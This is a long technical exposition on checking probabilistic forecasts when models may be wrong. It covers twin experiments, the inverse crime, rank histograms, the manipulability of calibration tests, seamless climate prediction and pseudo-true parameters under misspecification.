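In weather and ocean forecasting, the main unknown is often the present state of the system. Forecasters estimate it by data assimilation, which combines a running model with new observations. They can compare the estimate with observations they held back, but these are sparse, and nobody knows the true currents at every depth of an ocean. A twin experiment avoids this problem by treating one simulation as the truth. *Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments* (Yu, Fennel and colleagues, 2019) describes the steps. Researchers take synthetic observations from the "true" simulation, assimilate them into a second simulation that differs from the first, and measure how much closer the second simulation is to the truth than a run without the observations.

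In *Ensemble Kalman Filtering for Glacier Modeling*, Corcoran, Knudsen and colleagues (2022) used a model with two equations, one for a glacier's thickness and one for its length. They treated one run as the truth and started a second with the ice about 5% too thick, the initial snowfall 17% too high, and a 20% error in the slope of part of the glacier's bed. They then added random noise to observations from the true run and assimilated them into the second with an ensemble Kalman filter. This method moves each ensemble member towards a new observation, by more when the members disagree widely and by less when the observation is noisy. The filter brought the second run back close to the truth. Ensembles of seven to ten members did about as well as larger ones, and observations every 19 years were enough for the period before 1900.

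Such results help researchers plan real measurements. According to *Nonlinear Statistical Data Assimilation for HVCRA Neurons in the Avian Song System* (2016), a paper on the nerve cells behind birdsong, a successful twin experiment strongly suggests that the measured variables contain enough information to estimate the unmeasured ones, though it does not prove that the method will work on real recordings. A failure is more conclusive, because if the method cannot recover the state of a system that follows the model's equations exactly, there is little reason to expect it to work on one that does not.

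Leonard Smith calls this setting the perfect model scenario. In *Predictability past, predictability present* (Smith, 2006), he imagines a forecaster who has the true equations and unlimited computing power, but slightly inexact observations. Many present states fit those observations, and in a chaotic system the small differences between them grow quickly, so even this forecaster can give only probabilities. But the probabilities would be right, and unlikely events would happen only as often as forecast. The ensemble's only weakness would be its finite number of members.

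Smith contrasts this with model inadequacy, his term for misspecification. He considers it ubiquitous in physical science and argues that it leaves no correct parameter values to find. For example, he would set the freezing point of water to 0°C in a weather model with a resolution of one millimetre. At a resolution of 40 kilometres, it is unclear how the model's temperature relates to anything a thermometer measures. Smith thinks the only defensible choice there is the value that lets the model follow the observations longest, which need not be exactly zero. A twin experiment can show that a method recovers the freezing point used in the true run, but there may be no correct value to recover from real observations.

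### The inverse crime

An inverse problem is the task of inferring causes from measurements, such as the shape of an object from the waves it scatters. Researchers who work on these problems call it an "inverse crime" to generate synthetic data and analyse them with the same model. David Colton and Rainer Kress used the term in a 1992 textbook. They wanted the data to come from a program with "no connection" to the one that analyses them, because otherwise success would be trivial.

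Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, doubts that researchers should always avoid generating and fitting synthetic data with the same model. In one of his examples, a scientist infers the position of a flat mirror from a single reflected wave. Moving the mirror by half a wavelength leaves the reflection unchanged, so infinitely many positions fit the data perfectly. At a wavelength of 2 centimetres, positions 1 centimetre apart give identical data. A same-model test reveals this ambiguity, which cannot come from a mismatch between models and so must belong to the problem itself. The analysis also suggests measuring at a second frequency and keeping the position that fits both. Because a same-model test can expose a problem like this, passing one is not always trivial.

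Wirgin's second argument is weaker because it helps with choosing a model but not with judging one. Suppose the true relation between a parameter p and the data is p + 0.5p², but the analyst's model leaves out the squared term. If p is 0.4, the data and the analyst's estimate both equal 0.48, so the estimate is 20% too high. Wirgin concludes that someone who wants an accurate estimate should not use a model with no connection to the one behind the data. But if nature includes the squared term, the analyst will make the 20% error with real data, yet a test that leaves the term out of both the synthetic data and the fitted model will show no error. Wirgin himself points out that nobody can commit the inverse crime with real data, because the process behind them is unknown.

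A sensible compromise is to use the two kinds of test in sequence. Lionheart gives advice of this sort in *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, for a medical technique that maps electrical conductivity inside the body from voltages on the skin. The first test uses the same model to generate the data and to reconstruct the conductivity, with no noise, so a failure means that something is wrong with the program. After that, the synthetic data should come from an independent model, or at least from a much finer grid that does not simply subdivide the one used for reconstruction. The noise needs the same care, because researchers tend to add independent normal errors to every measurement, but a patient's movements or a poor electrode contact cause errors that affect many measurements together.

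Lionheart also warns against "tweaking", in which researchers adjust a program's settings until it reproduces an answer they already know. He recommends blind trials and publishing failures as well as successes. Tweaking can undermine any test on synthetic truth, even when a very different model generated the data, because the result then measures how well the settings suit the cases used to choose them.

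### A deliberately different truth

Clements and Hendry fitted straight lines to data simulated from a different model, the random walk. The random-walk model can be tested in the same way. Suppose that the true series has correlated shocks, with a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring shocks and none between shocks further apart, while the forecaster fits the usual model with independent shocks. At horizon 10, with 100 observed steps, the forecaster's 90% interval is still about ±10.9, but it contains the outcome only about 79% of the time. Simulation-based calibration would not have detected this shortfall if it had used data simulated from the forecaster's own model.

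Yu and colleagues measured how the choice of synthetic truth affects the results in a realistic case, using a regional ocean model of the Gulf of Mexico. In the identical twin test, the truth came from another run of the same model with a different starting state, winds and boundary conditions. In the nonidentical twin test, it came from a global ocean model with a different design. (Researchers often use "fraternal twin" for an intermediate case, in which both runs use the same type of model but with different physics or resolution.) The synthetic observations imitated satellite measurements of sea level and surface temperature, with or without profiles of temperature and salinity down to 1,000 metres. The table shows how much assimilation reduced the average error.

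| Quantity and observations | Identical twin | Nonidentical twin |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, satellite only | 45% | 29% |
| Current velocity, satellite only | 46% | 25% |
| Salinity, satellite only | 21% | 11% |
| Salinity, satellite and deep profiles | 27% | 23% |

The identical twin test overstated the value of the satellites and understated that of the deep profiles. Adding the profiles increased the reduction in salinity error by only 6 percentage points, compared with 12 in the nonidentical twin test. An agency that relied on the first result might spend too little on instruments that measure below the surface. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure that identical twins share. Once the satellite data have corrected the large currents, the model fills in the small ones correctly because the same model produced them. This made the method look better than it was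 even near the site of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where the nonidentical twin test showed much less improvement in the small currents.

The nonidentical result is more believable, but its relevance depends on whether the two models differ from each other in the way that the regional model differs from the sea. Oceanographers had proposed a criterion for this: the error between the truth and an uncorrected run should grow about as fast as the error between a good ocean model and the real ocean. For sea level, the real error grew by 0.042 centimetres a day, compared with 0.040 for the identical twin and 0.048 for the nonidentical one. Both met the criterion, and the identical twin was slightly closer, yet it gave misleading results. Yu and colleagues concluded that matching the growth of error in a single quantity is not enough to make a pair of models credible, and left open how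 best to choose a credible pair.

Their nonidentical pair was not fully independent either. The regional model took its starting state and boundary conditions from the same global model that supplied the truth. In a forecast of the real ocean, those inputs would contain errors. Two ocean models may also share simplifications because their designers learned the same physics and faced the same limits on computing power. Testing one against the other cannot reveal a mistake they share. The nonidentical twin did give results very similar to those from an earlier experiment with real observations, but that evidence comes from outside the synthetic test.

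In the random walk example, coverage can depend strongly on how the synthetic truth is chosen to differ from the fitted model. If the correlation between neighbouring shocks were 0.1 instead of 0.4, coverage at horizon 10 would be about 87%, close to the intended 90%. If it were −0.4, coverage would be above 99% and the interval would be much too wide. A forecaster could report any of these figures by testing on a different synthetic truth, so choosing among them requires a view about the real shocks.

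*Predictability of climate tipping focusing on the internal variability of the Earth* (2024) describes experiments in which the forecaster's model lacks some specific information about the model that generates the synthetic truth. The results show how much that omission degrades the forecast. The forecaster can repeat the experiment for every plausible omission, and failure on a mild one is a reason to doubt the method. But a programmer has to write each alternative truth, so the tests cover only omissions that someone has thought of.

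| Test | Claim it can refute | Claim it cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration, ranking parameters | The program computes the posterior correctly, on average over the prior | The program uses the data; the equations describe the world |
| Simulation-based calibration, ranking the likelihood | The program makes proper use of the data | The program uses every observation in a long record; the equations describe the world |
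| Posterior SBC | The program computes the posterior correctly near the observed data | The equations describe the world |
| Identical twin experiment | The method and observations would suffice if the model were perfect | They will suffice for the real system |
| Truth from a different or richer model | The method tolerates this particular difference | The method tolerates the difference between the model and the world |

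## What does a good record on past data establish?

Real outcomes can reveal an error that nobody thought to build into a synthetic truth. But the real record has a fixed length, nobody can rerun it under different conditions, and the forecaster has usually used part of it to fit the model.

### Data for fitting and data for testing

Fitting makes a model agree with some features of the record even if its equations are wrong. For example, the steps simulated by a fitted random walk will have the same average and standard deviation as the real steps, apart from chance differences, so the forecaster can't learn from this match whether the equation is right.

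The problem grows with the number of parameters. Suppose a regression with 20 coefficients is fitted to 100 observations, and the noise has a variance of 1. The average squared residual will be about 0.8, because the fitted coefficients absorb a fifth of the noise. For new observations under the same conditions, the average squared error will be about 1.2, because errors in the coefficients add to the noise. A forecaster who took 0.8 as the variance would state 90% intervals of ±1.47. These would contain about 90% of the fitted observations but only about 82% of new ones.

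Forecasters therefore hold back some of the data. With a time series, they fit the model to the earlier part and forecast the later part. Weather services also produce hindcasts, in which they run today's model from past starting states and compare the results with what happened.

Held-back data lose their value if the forecaster also uses them to choose a model. Suppose ten candidate models all produce intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes but that cover only 70%, and the forecaster tests each model on ten held-back outcomes. Each model has a 15% chance of covering nine or more. If the ten results are independent, at least one model has that good a record 80% of the time, and the forecaster may then report it as if that were the only model tested.

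A posterior predictive check can use the same data as the fit, but it tests features of the data that the fit did not force the model to match. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) describes the procedure. The forecaster draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a data set from each, and checks whether the real data look typical of the simulated ones, judged by a statistic that the forecaster has to choose.

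Suppose the real series has 100 steps, and neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.5, but the forecaster fits the usual random walk with independent steps. If the chosen statistic is the standard deviation of the steps, the model passes, because the forecaster already matched it to the data when fitting the model. If the statistic is the correlation between neighbouring steps, the model fails, because the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.2 in about 95% of the simulated series but near 0.5 in the real one.

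Dax and colleagues call these checks one of the few diagnostics sensitive to misspecification. They add that a failed check may instead result from inaccurate computation, and that passing is not sufficient evidence of a good fit. A forecaster who cares about changes over ten steps should choose a statistic that measures them, such as the variance of ten-step changes.

### Ranks, spread and error

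The other common checks compare a set of past forecasts with their outcomes. A rank histogram counts how often the outcome took each rank among the ensemble members. As in simulation-based calibration, the histogram should be flat. A U shape suggests too little spread, a dome suggests too much, and a slope suggests bias. But here the outcomes are real observations rather than simulations from the model, so the histogram can reveal errors in the model's equations.

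The histogram needs many forecasts. With 20 members and two months of daily forecasts, each of the 21 ranks should occur only about three times, so chance alone will make the histogram uneven. Grouping the ranks into fewer bins makes a real departure from flatness easier to see.

Forecasters also compare the spread of the ensemble with the error of its mean. Suppose that nine members and the outcome are independent draws from a distribution with variance 9. The mean of the members then differs from the centre of the distribution with a variance of 9/9, or 1. The outcome differs from the centre with a variance of 9, so the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is 10. For n members, the general relation is

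expected squared error = (n + 1)/n × expected ensemble variance.

Dirkson and Buehner report that weather centres often tune and monitor their ensembles with this comparison alone. The comparison needs two corrections. If the thermometer has an error variance of 1, the measured squared error in the example will be 11, and the forecaster has to subtract the 1. A constant bias of one degree also adds 1 to the squared error, which makes the ensemble appear to have too little spread.

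### How wrong forecasts pass

Dawid showed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that even a very simple forecast can look calibrated. A forecaster assumes that each day is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of rain, and starts with a uniform prior for that chance. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast for the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2). In the long run the forecast approaches the observed frequency of rain, so it rains about as often as forecast.

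Suppose the real weather is a Markov chain, with a 70% chance of rain after a rainy day and a 30% chance after a dry one. Half of all days are then rainy, the forecasts approach 50%, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. Dawid's remedy was to check the forecasts on only the days that follow a rainy day. It rains on 70% of those days, so the forecasts fail. His theorem allows this selection because it uses only what the forecaster already knew.

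The fault also affects monthly totals. The independent-trials model gives a standard deviation of 2.7 for the number of rainy days in a 30-day month, while the true value is 4.1. A farmer who relied on the model would see very wet and very dry months much more often than it predicts.

Errors can also cancel between forecasts. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill warned that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting and colleagues gave his example exact numbers, using the same simulated weather as for their ideal and climatological forecasters. A master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One always sets the centre 0.5 too high, another always sets it 0.5 too low, and the third sets it correctly but uses a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

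The 90% intervals cover about 86% of outcomes for each of the two students with a bias, and 97% for the student with the wide forecasts. Across all three students, they cover 89%. The two opposite biases alone would produce a U-shaped histogram even though both students' forecasts have exactly the right spread, so widening those forecasts would be the wrong correction. The wide forecasts alone would produce a dome. With all three students combined, the histogram is almost flat. The share of outcomes below any stated quantile differs from the stated probability by at most 0.0032, which is too little to detect in a record of ordinary length.

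Sorting the forecasts by student would expose all three, but a forecaster doesn't usually know which days belong together. Gneiting and colleagues recommend also comparing the long-run distribution of the forecasts with that of the outcomes. In Hamill's example, the overall variance is about 2.4 for the forecasts and 2.0 for the outcomes.

### Three conditions that can offset one another

Dirkson and Buehner showed that this kind of cancellation can also occur in a single ensemble with no average bias. They described exchangeability in terms of means, variances and covariances, which gives three conditions:

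- A member and the outcome have the same mean over all forecasts.
- They have the same variance over all forecasts. This is the variability of the weather from day to day, not the spread within one ensemble.
- Two members vary together as strongly as a member and the outcome do, so their covariances are equal.

Call the departures from these conditions the mean bias, the variance bias and the covariance bias, each measured as the ensemble's value minus the correct one. Dirkson and Buehner proved that the comparison of spread with error combines them as follows:

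expected (scaled spread − squared error) = −(mean bias)² + variance bias − 2 × covariance bias.

A correct ensemble gives zero, but so does any set of biases that add up to zero. The simulations used three such sets, with 50 members and 100,000 forecasts each. In all three, the outcome had mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each member.

| Ensemble | Mean | Variance of a member | Covariance between members | Covariance with outcome | Rank histogram |
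|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | −0.3 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 | Sloped and domed |
| Too variable | 0 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 1.80 | Flat |
| Not variable enough | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Flat |

All three passed the comparison of spread with error. The rank histogram caught the biased ensemble but not the other two.

The too-variable ensemble is badly wrong on individual days. Its parameters imply that the outcome is usually close to 0.54 times the ensemble mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.15. When the ensemble mean is near 0, the 90% interval is about ±1.4, which is far wider than necessary and practically always contains the outcome. When the ensemble mean is 3, the interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4, and the outcome falls below it about half the time. Coverage over all days is still about 90% because forecasts this extreme are rare. This ensemble would be particularly misleading about heatwaves,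 since its members exceed the threshold for the hottest 5% of days about 21% of the time, compared with under 2% for the ensemble that is not variable enough.

Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in Canada's operational global ensemble, which has 20 members and a resolution of about 25 kilometres. They compared five-day temperature forecasts for 12 July to 12 September, at a level usually less than a kilometre above the sea, with the weather service's own later estimate of the temperature. Over much of the southeastern United States, the forecasts varied substantially more than the actual temperatures. But the variance bias was about twice the covariance bias, so the two terms cancelled. After the researchers subtracted the average bias, spread and error agreed within statistical uncertainty and the rank histogram was approximately flat. The ensemble still overstated the chance of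 temperatures in the top 5% of the local range.

Misreading these checks can make forecasts worse. In another simulated case, the members had a variance of 4 instead of 1, but the correlation between members was correct at 0.9. The ensemble variance was 0.4, the squared error was about 1.0, and the histogram had a U shape. The right correction was to halve every member's distance from the long-run mean, which reduces both the ensemble variance and the squared error to 0.1. The usual response to a U shape, however, is to add spread. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.6 to each member made the spread match the error and flattened the histogram, so the record looked perfect even though the errors were about three times as large as necessary.

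Dirkson and Buehner propose reporting three statistics separately for each location and horizon: the mean bias, the variance bias, and the difference between the two correlations. This prevents the errors from cancelling in a single number. Each statistic still averages over all the forecasts, so it could miss a fault that reverses between, say, wet and dry weeks. Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012, *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles*) instead sort the forecasts into groups and make a histogram for each. As in Dawid's example, the grouping must not depend on the outcome. If we select only the days with record high temperatures, even a perfect forecast will appear too low.

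### Correct at one step and wrong at ten

A random walk provides an example similar to Dawid's Markov chain, in which the harm increases with the horizon. Suppose the true shocks have variance σ² and a correlation of 0.5 from one step to the next, 0.25 over two steps, 0.125 over three, and so on. The forecaster uses the right variance but assumes the shocks are independent. For simplicity, the drift is known.

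At one step, the forecaster's 90% interval is ±1.645σ. Averaged over many forecasts, the next shock really does have variance σ², so the coverage is 90% and the rank histogram is flat. Over h steps, the forecaster assumes that the variances simply add up to h·σ². But among h shocks there are h − k pairs that lie k steps apart, and each pair adds 2 × 0.5ᵏ × σ². The true variance is therefore

σ² × [h + 2 × (the sum of (h − k) × 0.5ᵏ for k from 1 to h − 1)] = σ² × (3h − 4 + 4/2ʰ).

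At horizon 10, the true variance is 26.0σ² instead of the assumed 10σ², so the true standard deviation is √2.6, or 1.61, times the assumed one. The interval therefore reaches only 1.645/1.61 = 1.02 true standard deviations on each side, a range that contains 69% of a normal distribution. As the horizon grows, the variance ratio approaches 3 and the coverage approaches 66%.

| Horizon | Assumed variance, in units of σ² | True variance, in units of σ² | Coverage of the 90% interval |
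|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.1 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 | 26.0 | 69% |
| 50 | 50 | 146 | 66% |

Including uncertainty about the drift would not solve the problem, because the forecaster calculates the drift's standard error from the same assumption of independence. In a long record, that standard error is too small by roughly the same factor.

The forecaster needs to check whether the errors depend on one another, because a longer record of one-step forecasts would only make the flat histogram flatter. Gneiting and colleagues note that statisticians evaluating one-step forecasts supplement the histogram check with tests for independence. The simplest test calculates the correlation between each one-step error and the next. If the shocks are independent, this correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 steps. A value near 0.5 is five standard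 errors from zero, so the test would almost certainly reveal the fault. Dawid's method of selection would also reveal it, because after a shock of +2σ, the next one has a mean of +σ and the one-step interval covers it only about 77% of the time.

A direct test at horizon 10 is much weaker, because a record of 100 steps contains only ten non-overlapping ten-step forecasts. If the true coverage is 69%, there is still about a one-in-three chance that eight or more of the ten intervals contain the outcome, and that result would not look alarming.

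The test for dependence can miss a weak but lasting correlation, which can reduce coverage as much as a strong, brief one. Suppose that 95% of the variance in one-step errors comes from independent shocks and 5% from a slow component whose correlation from one step to the next is 0.95. Neighbouring errors then have a correlation of less than 0.05, which would equal two standard errors only after about 1,800 steps. With 100 steps, the model would usually pass the test, yet coverage would be about 84% at horizon 10 and 70% at horizon 100. Long-range forecasts therefore depend on features of the process that may be almost undetectable in a short record of one-step errors.

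### Passing without any knowledge

The forecasters so far were wrong by accident, but a forecaster who knows how the test works can also aim to pass it. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example in which the tester only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster starts with 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so the averages agree almost exactly after a few months, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather.

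This trick would usually fail a proper calibration test, which evaluates the days with each forecast separately. But in 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass that test too, whatever the weather. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reviews the result and its consequences. The calibration score is the average squared difference between each forecast value and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast, weighted by the share of such days. A score of zero is perfect. Foster and Vohra showed that some randomised forecasting rule makes the score as small as we like, with a probability as close to one as we like, on every sequence of outcomes.

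The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The forecaster may use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. If the opponent has to announce a strategy first, which may include random choices, the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed value. In a long enough game, this keeps the expected score below 1/k. The minimax theorem for such games implies that the order of announcement doesn't matter, so the forecaster has a randomised strategy that guarantees the same bound without knowing the opponent's strategy.

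The forecaster has to randomise because an opponent who can predict the forecast can defeat any fixed rule, as in Belot's proof, by making it snow exactly when the forecast is below 50%. If the forecaster picks 49% or 51% at random, the opponent has to decide whether it snows without knowing which number will come up, and so can no longer make the 49% days snowy and the 51% days dry.

Checking more groups of days catches some bad forecasts, but it does not fix the test. In an example from Foster and Vohra, the weather repeats two dry days and two rainy days forever, and the forecast is always 50%. This forecast is right on average over all days, over the odd-numbered days and over the even-numbered days. It fails only on a more specific group, such as the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a forecaster can pass on every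 group that a computer program could select from past data, including Dawid's selection of days after rain.

Other tests have the same weakness. Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test gives a result after a fixed number of days and passes correct forecasts with 95% probability, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also pass it with 95% probability. Keeping the test secret does not help if the forecaster knows which tests are possible, because a random choice among such tests is itself such a test.

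Later work recovers some ability to tell knowledge from ignorance, but each result adds a requirement:

- **A complete theory in advance.** Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a forecaster can manipulate any test that rarely rejects the truth and uses only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Tests exist that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing, but they require forecasts for every possible history, such as what the forecaster would say on Wednesday if it rained on Tuesday. Foster and Vohra warn that such a test may take extremely long to reject an ignorant forecaster.
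- **Limited computing power.** Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, for which no efficient method on an ordinary computer is known.
- **A restricted class of processes.** If the tester knows that the process allows a forecaster to learn enough by some date to predict long-run frequencies, the forecaster can be required to name that date. A test of the later predictions then separates informed from uninformed forecasters.
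- **A competitor who knows the truth.** If one of two forecasters is informed, the tester can find out which. If neither is, Olszewski and Sandroni showed that both can still pass.

These results matter less for an honest forecaster with a fitted stochastic model. Such a model is a complete theory, because it gives a forecast after any history, and nobody designed the random walk to balance its own errors. The useful question is then how likely a wrong model would have been to pass the same test. But someone who repeatedly adjusts a model until its past forecasts look calibrated is doing informally what Foster and Vohra's forecaster does by design. The adjusted model's fit to past outcomes may be little evidence of how well it will forecast future ones.

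### From seasonal forecasts to climate projections

Climate science has an especially large gap between the forecasts that researchers can check and those that people need. Seasonal forecasts look only a few months ahead, so researchers can check hindcasts against decades of outcomes, but a projection of rainfall at the end of the century has no outcome yet. Agreement with the past century's climate is not enough to show that such a projection is reliable. In lecture slides, Palmer noted that different representations of physical processes can have similar effects on the climate, so errors in one can compensate for errors in another.

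Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008), in *Toward seamless prediction*, proposed using the record of seasonal forecasts to judge long-term climate projections. If seasonal forecasts of a wet winter are overconfident in a region, their method reduces the confidence of the climate projection for that region accordingly. They demonstrated it on regional rainfall projections prepared for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, using seasonal hindcasts from several European models.

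Scaife, Buontempo and colleagues (2009) disagreed in *Toward seamless prediction*, a comment on the paper of the same title. They objected that seasonal forecasts estimate the climate's internal variability, and so are largely irrelevant to its long-term response to an external influence such as greenhouse gases. This is how Palmer and Weisheimer (2018) summarise the objection in *A Simple Pedagogical Model Linking Initial-Value Reliability with Trustworthiness*. Peter Stott and colleagues raised a similar doubt in a 2016 review about attributing extreme weather to climate change. They argued that the forecast record is harder to interpret there, because attribution can be reliable even for events that nobody can predict. Christensen and Berner (2018), in a talk titled *Seamless Prediction*, also asked whether any link had been established between the reliability of seasonal forecasts and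 that of long-term climate projections.

Palmer and Weisheimer answered with a toy system in which balls drop onto a ridge between two channels, each leading to a cup. In the model, a ball that lands to the right of the ridge ends up in the right-hand cup. In "reality", the channels twist, so the same ball ends up in the left-hand cup. Half of the balls reach each cup in both versions, so the model's long-run record is perfect. Then a fan, which stands for greenhouse gases, blows more balls to the left of the ridge. The model predicts more balls in the left-hand cup, but in reality more reach the right-hand one.

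Forecasts made before the fan is on can expose the fault. Palmer and Weisheimer considered six sets of starting positions:

| Starting position | Forecast chance of left-hand cup | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand channel, below the twist | 100% | 100% |
| Right-hand channel, below the twist | 0% | 0% |
| On the ridge | 50% | 50% |
| At the twist | 100% | 50% |
| Right of the ridge, above the twist | 0% | 100% |
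| Left of the ridge, above the twist | 100% | 0% |

If the six sets are equally common, the ball reaches the left-hand cup half the time whether the forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%. The forecasts therefore contain no useful information, even though the model's long-run frequencies are exactly right. The ridge is also the basis for the reply to Stott and colleagues. Nobody can predict where a ball on the ridge will go, but a calibrated model must still give the correct 50%.

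Palmer and Weisheimer conclude that calibrated forecasts are a necessary but "certainly not sufficient" condition for confidence in a model's response to an external influence. The toy system supports "not sufficient" better than "necessary". A fault in the response can appear in its short forecasts, but the system was built so that the same twist affects both. If the fan also bent the channels slowly over many years, no forecast made before it was switched on would reveal the change. Conversely, seasonal forecasts might fail because of errors in the ocean's starting state, which need not affect the response a century later. A poor seasonal record is therefore a reason to look for a fault in the model, but it counts against the projection only if that fault also affects the long-term response.

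Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer (2016), in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability*, tested the 2008 proposal by running one atmospheric model at two resolutions and treating the high-resolution version as reality. They measured how well the low-resolution version's seasonal hindcasts matched it for the late twentieth century, then used the result to adjust the low-resolution projections for the late twenty-first century. The adjusted rainfall probabilities were closer to the high-resolution projection than the original ones were.

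This is evidence that the method can work for fast processes such as clouds and convection. But the two versions shared most of their equations, and both used prescribed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The test therefore excluded errors in the ocean's response to warming, which is one of the slow processes that Scaife's objection concerns. O'Reilly (2020) instead adjusted projections for Europe over the next 40 to 50 years by comparing simulations with observations from 1920 to 2016. That record includes a response to rising greenhouse gases, but it contains only one history and very few separate 40-year periods.

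The forecasts often fail the proposed condition. Palmer and Weisheimer examined European rainfall hindcasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with 80 starting dates between 1989 and 2008. For days 4 to 11, the forecast probabilities of a dry week matched the observed frequencies well. From days 12 to 18 onward, dry weeks were about equally frequent whatever probability was forecast. They think slowly growing model error is the likely cause, because errors in the starting state would have shown up sooner. An earlier assessment of the centre's seasonal forecasts rated its forecasts of dry summers in northern Europe "dangerously useless", but found its rainfall forecasts for several other regions perfectly calibrated.

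## What does fitting do when every version of the model is wrong?

When a model is misspecified, there is no true parameter value to estimate, according to lecture notes from Stanford. Fitting still produces an estimate, and with enough data it usually settles at the best-fitting wrong value, which statisticians define exactly and call the pseudo-true parameter.

### Where the estimates go

Write g(x) for the probability that the real process gives to an outcome x, and f(x|θ) for the probability under the model with parameter θ. For continuous outcomes, these are densities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

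D(θ) = ∫ g(x) · log[g(x) / f(x|θ)] dx.

To compute the divergence, we divide each outcome's real probability by the model's probability for it, take the logarithm, and average the results, weighting each outcome by its real probability. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. When every version of the model is wrong, the best-fitting version is the one whose θ makes the divergence smallest.

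Maximum likelihood can estimate this value even when g is unknown. *Model Selection* (Hansen, 2019) shows that the divergence equals a constant minus the expected value of log f(x|θ), and that the constant doesn't depend on the model. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ with the highest average of log f(x|θ) over the data. With more data, that average approaches the expected value, so the estimate approaches the θ with the lowest divergence.

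Suppose a forecaster records whether each half of a day is wet. In reality, 50% of days are dry throughout, 30% have one wet half and 20% are wet throughout, and the days are independent. The forecaster's model treats every half-day as an independent trial with the same chance of rain, p, so it assigns the three kinds of day the probabilities (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p². To get 20% of days wet throughout, p would have to be 45%, but to get 50% dry throughout, it would have to be 29%.

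The divergence is 0.069 at p = 30%, 0.057 at 35% and 0.068 at 40%. Its minimum is at 35%, the real share of wet half-days. With that value, the model gives a probability of 42% to a dry day, 46% to a day with one wet half and 12% to a day that is wet throughout. The last figure is badly wrong, even though the model has the right share of wet half-days.

Bayesian fitting leads to the same result because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In the example, each day raises the log-likelihood of 35% relative to that of 30% by an average of 0.0116. After 1,000 days, the likelihood of 35% is typically about 100,000 times that of 30%, which outweighs any reasonable prior preference for 30%.

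Berk studied this behaviour for posteriors in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Halbert White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood estimates also converge to a well-defined limit, which may not be the right value for the quantity of interest. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012) that the posterior becomes approximately normal as it narrows around this limit. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), gave conditions under which the posterior also concentrates near the minimum when the model has infinitely many parameters. White later wrote a book on the subject that covers dependent data, such as time series. In a review of the book, Cosma Shalizi notes that estimates are often still approximately normally distributed even when the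 model is badly wrong.

Berk also found that when several wrong parameters fit equally well, the posterior need not settle on any of them. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 96% chance that the posterior gives one of the two values a probability of at least 99%, and which one is a matter of luck. A forecaster who ignored the data and kept equal weights on the two values would have given heads the correct probability of 50%.

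The logarithm in the divergence also makes the best-fitting wrong parameter sensitive to rare events, because log f(x|θ) is a very large negative number when the model gives almost no probability to something that happens. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* warns that removing one outlier, or slightly changing the tails of the model, can therefore change the estimates greatly. Suppose 99% of shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 10. A fitted normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.41, so its 90% intervals are 41% wider than the ordinary shocks require and cover 97% of all shocks.

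### Certainty about a wrong answer

The real chance that a day is wet throughout is 20%. With 100 days of data, the half-day model typically gives a 90% interval of about 9% to 16% for that chance. With 10,000 days, the interval narrows to 11.9% to 12.6%, which makes the forecaster more certain of a wrong answer.

The interval for p itself also has the wrong width, even if we judge it only by how often it contains the best-fitting value of 35%. The reason lies in two quantities that are equal in a well-specified model but usually differ in a misspecified one. For a model with one parameter, both describe how the log-likelihood of a single observation behaves at the best-fitting wrong parameter:

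- A is the average curvature, which is minus the expected second derivative of log f(x|θ) with respect to θ.
- B is the expected square of the first derivative, or slope.

Both averages are over the real distribution g. At the best-fitting wrong parameter, the expected slope is zero. In a sample of n independent observations, the average slope differs from zero by chance, with variance B/n. The likelihood reaches its maximum where the average slope is zero. Since the slope changes at rate A, the estimate misses the best-fitting value by about the average slope divided by A. The two variances are therefore

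stated variance = 1/(nA)

actual sampling variance = B/(nA²).

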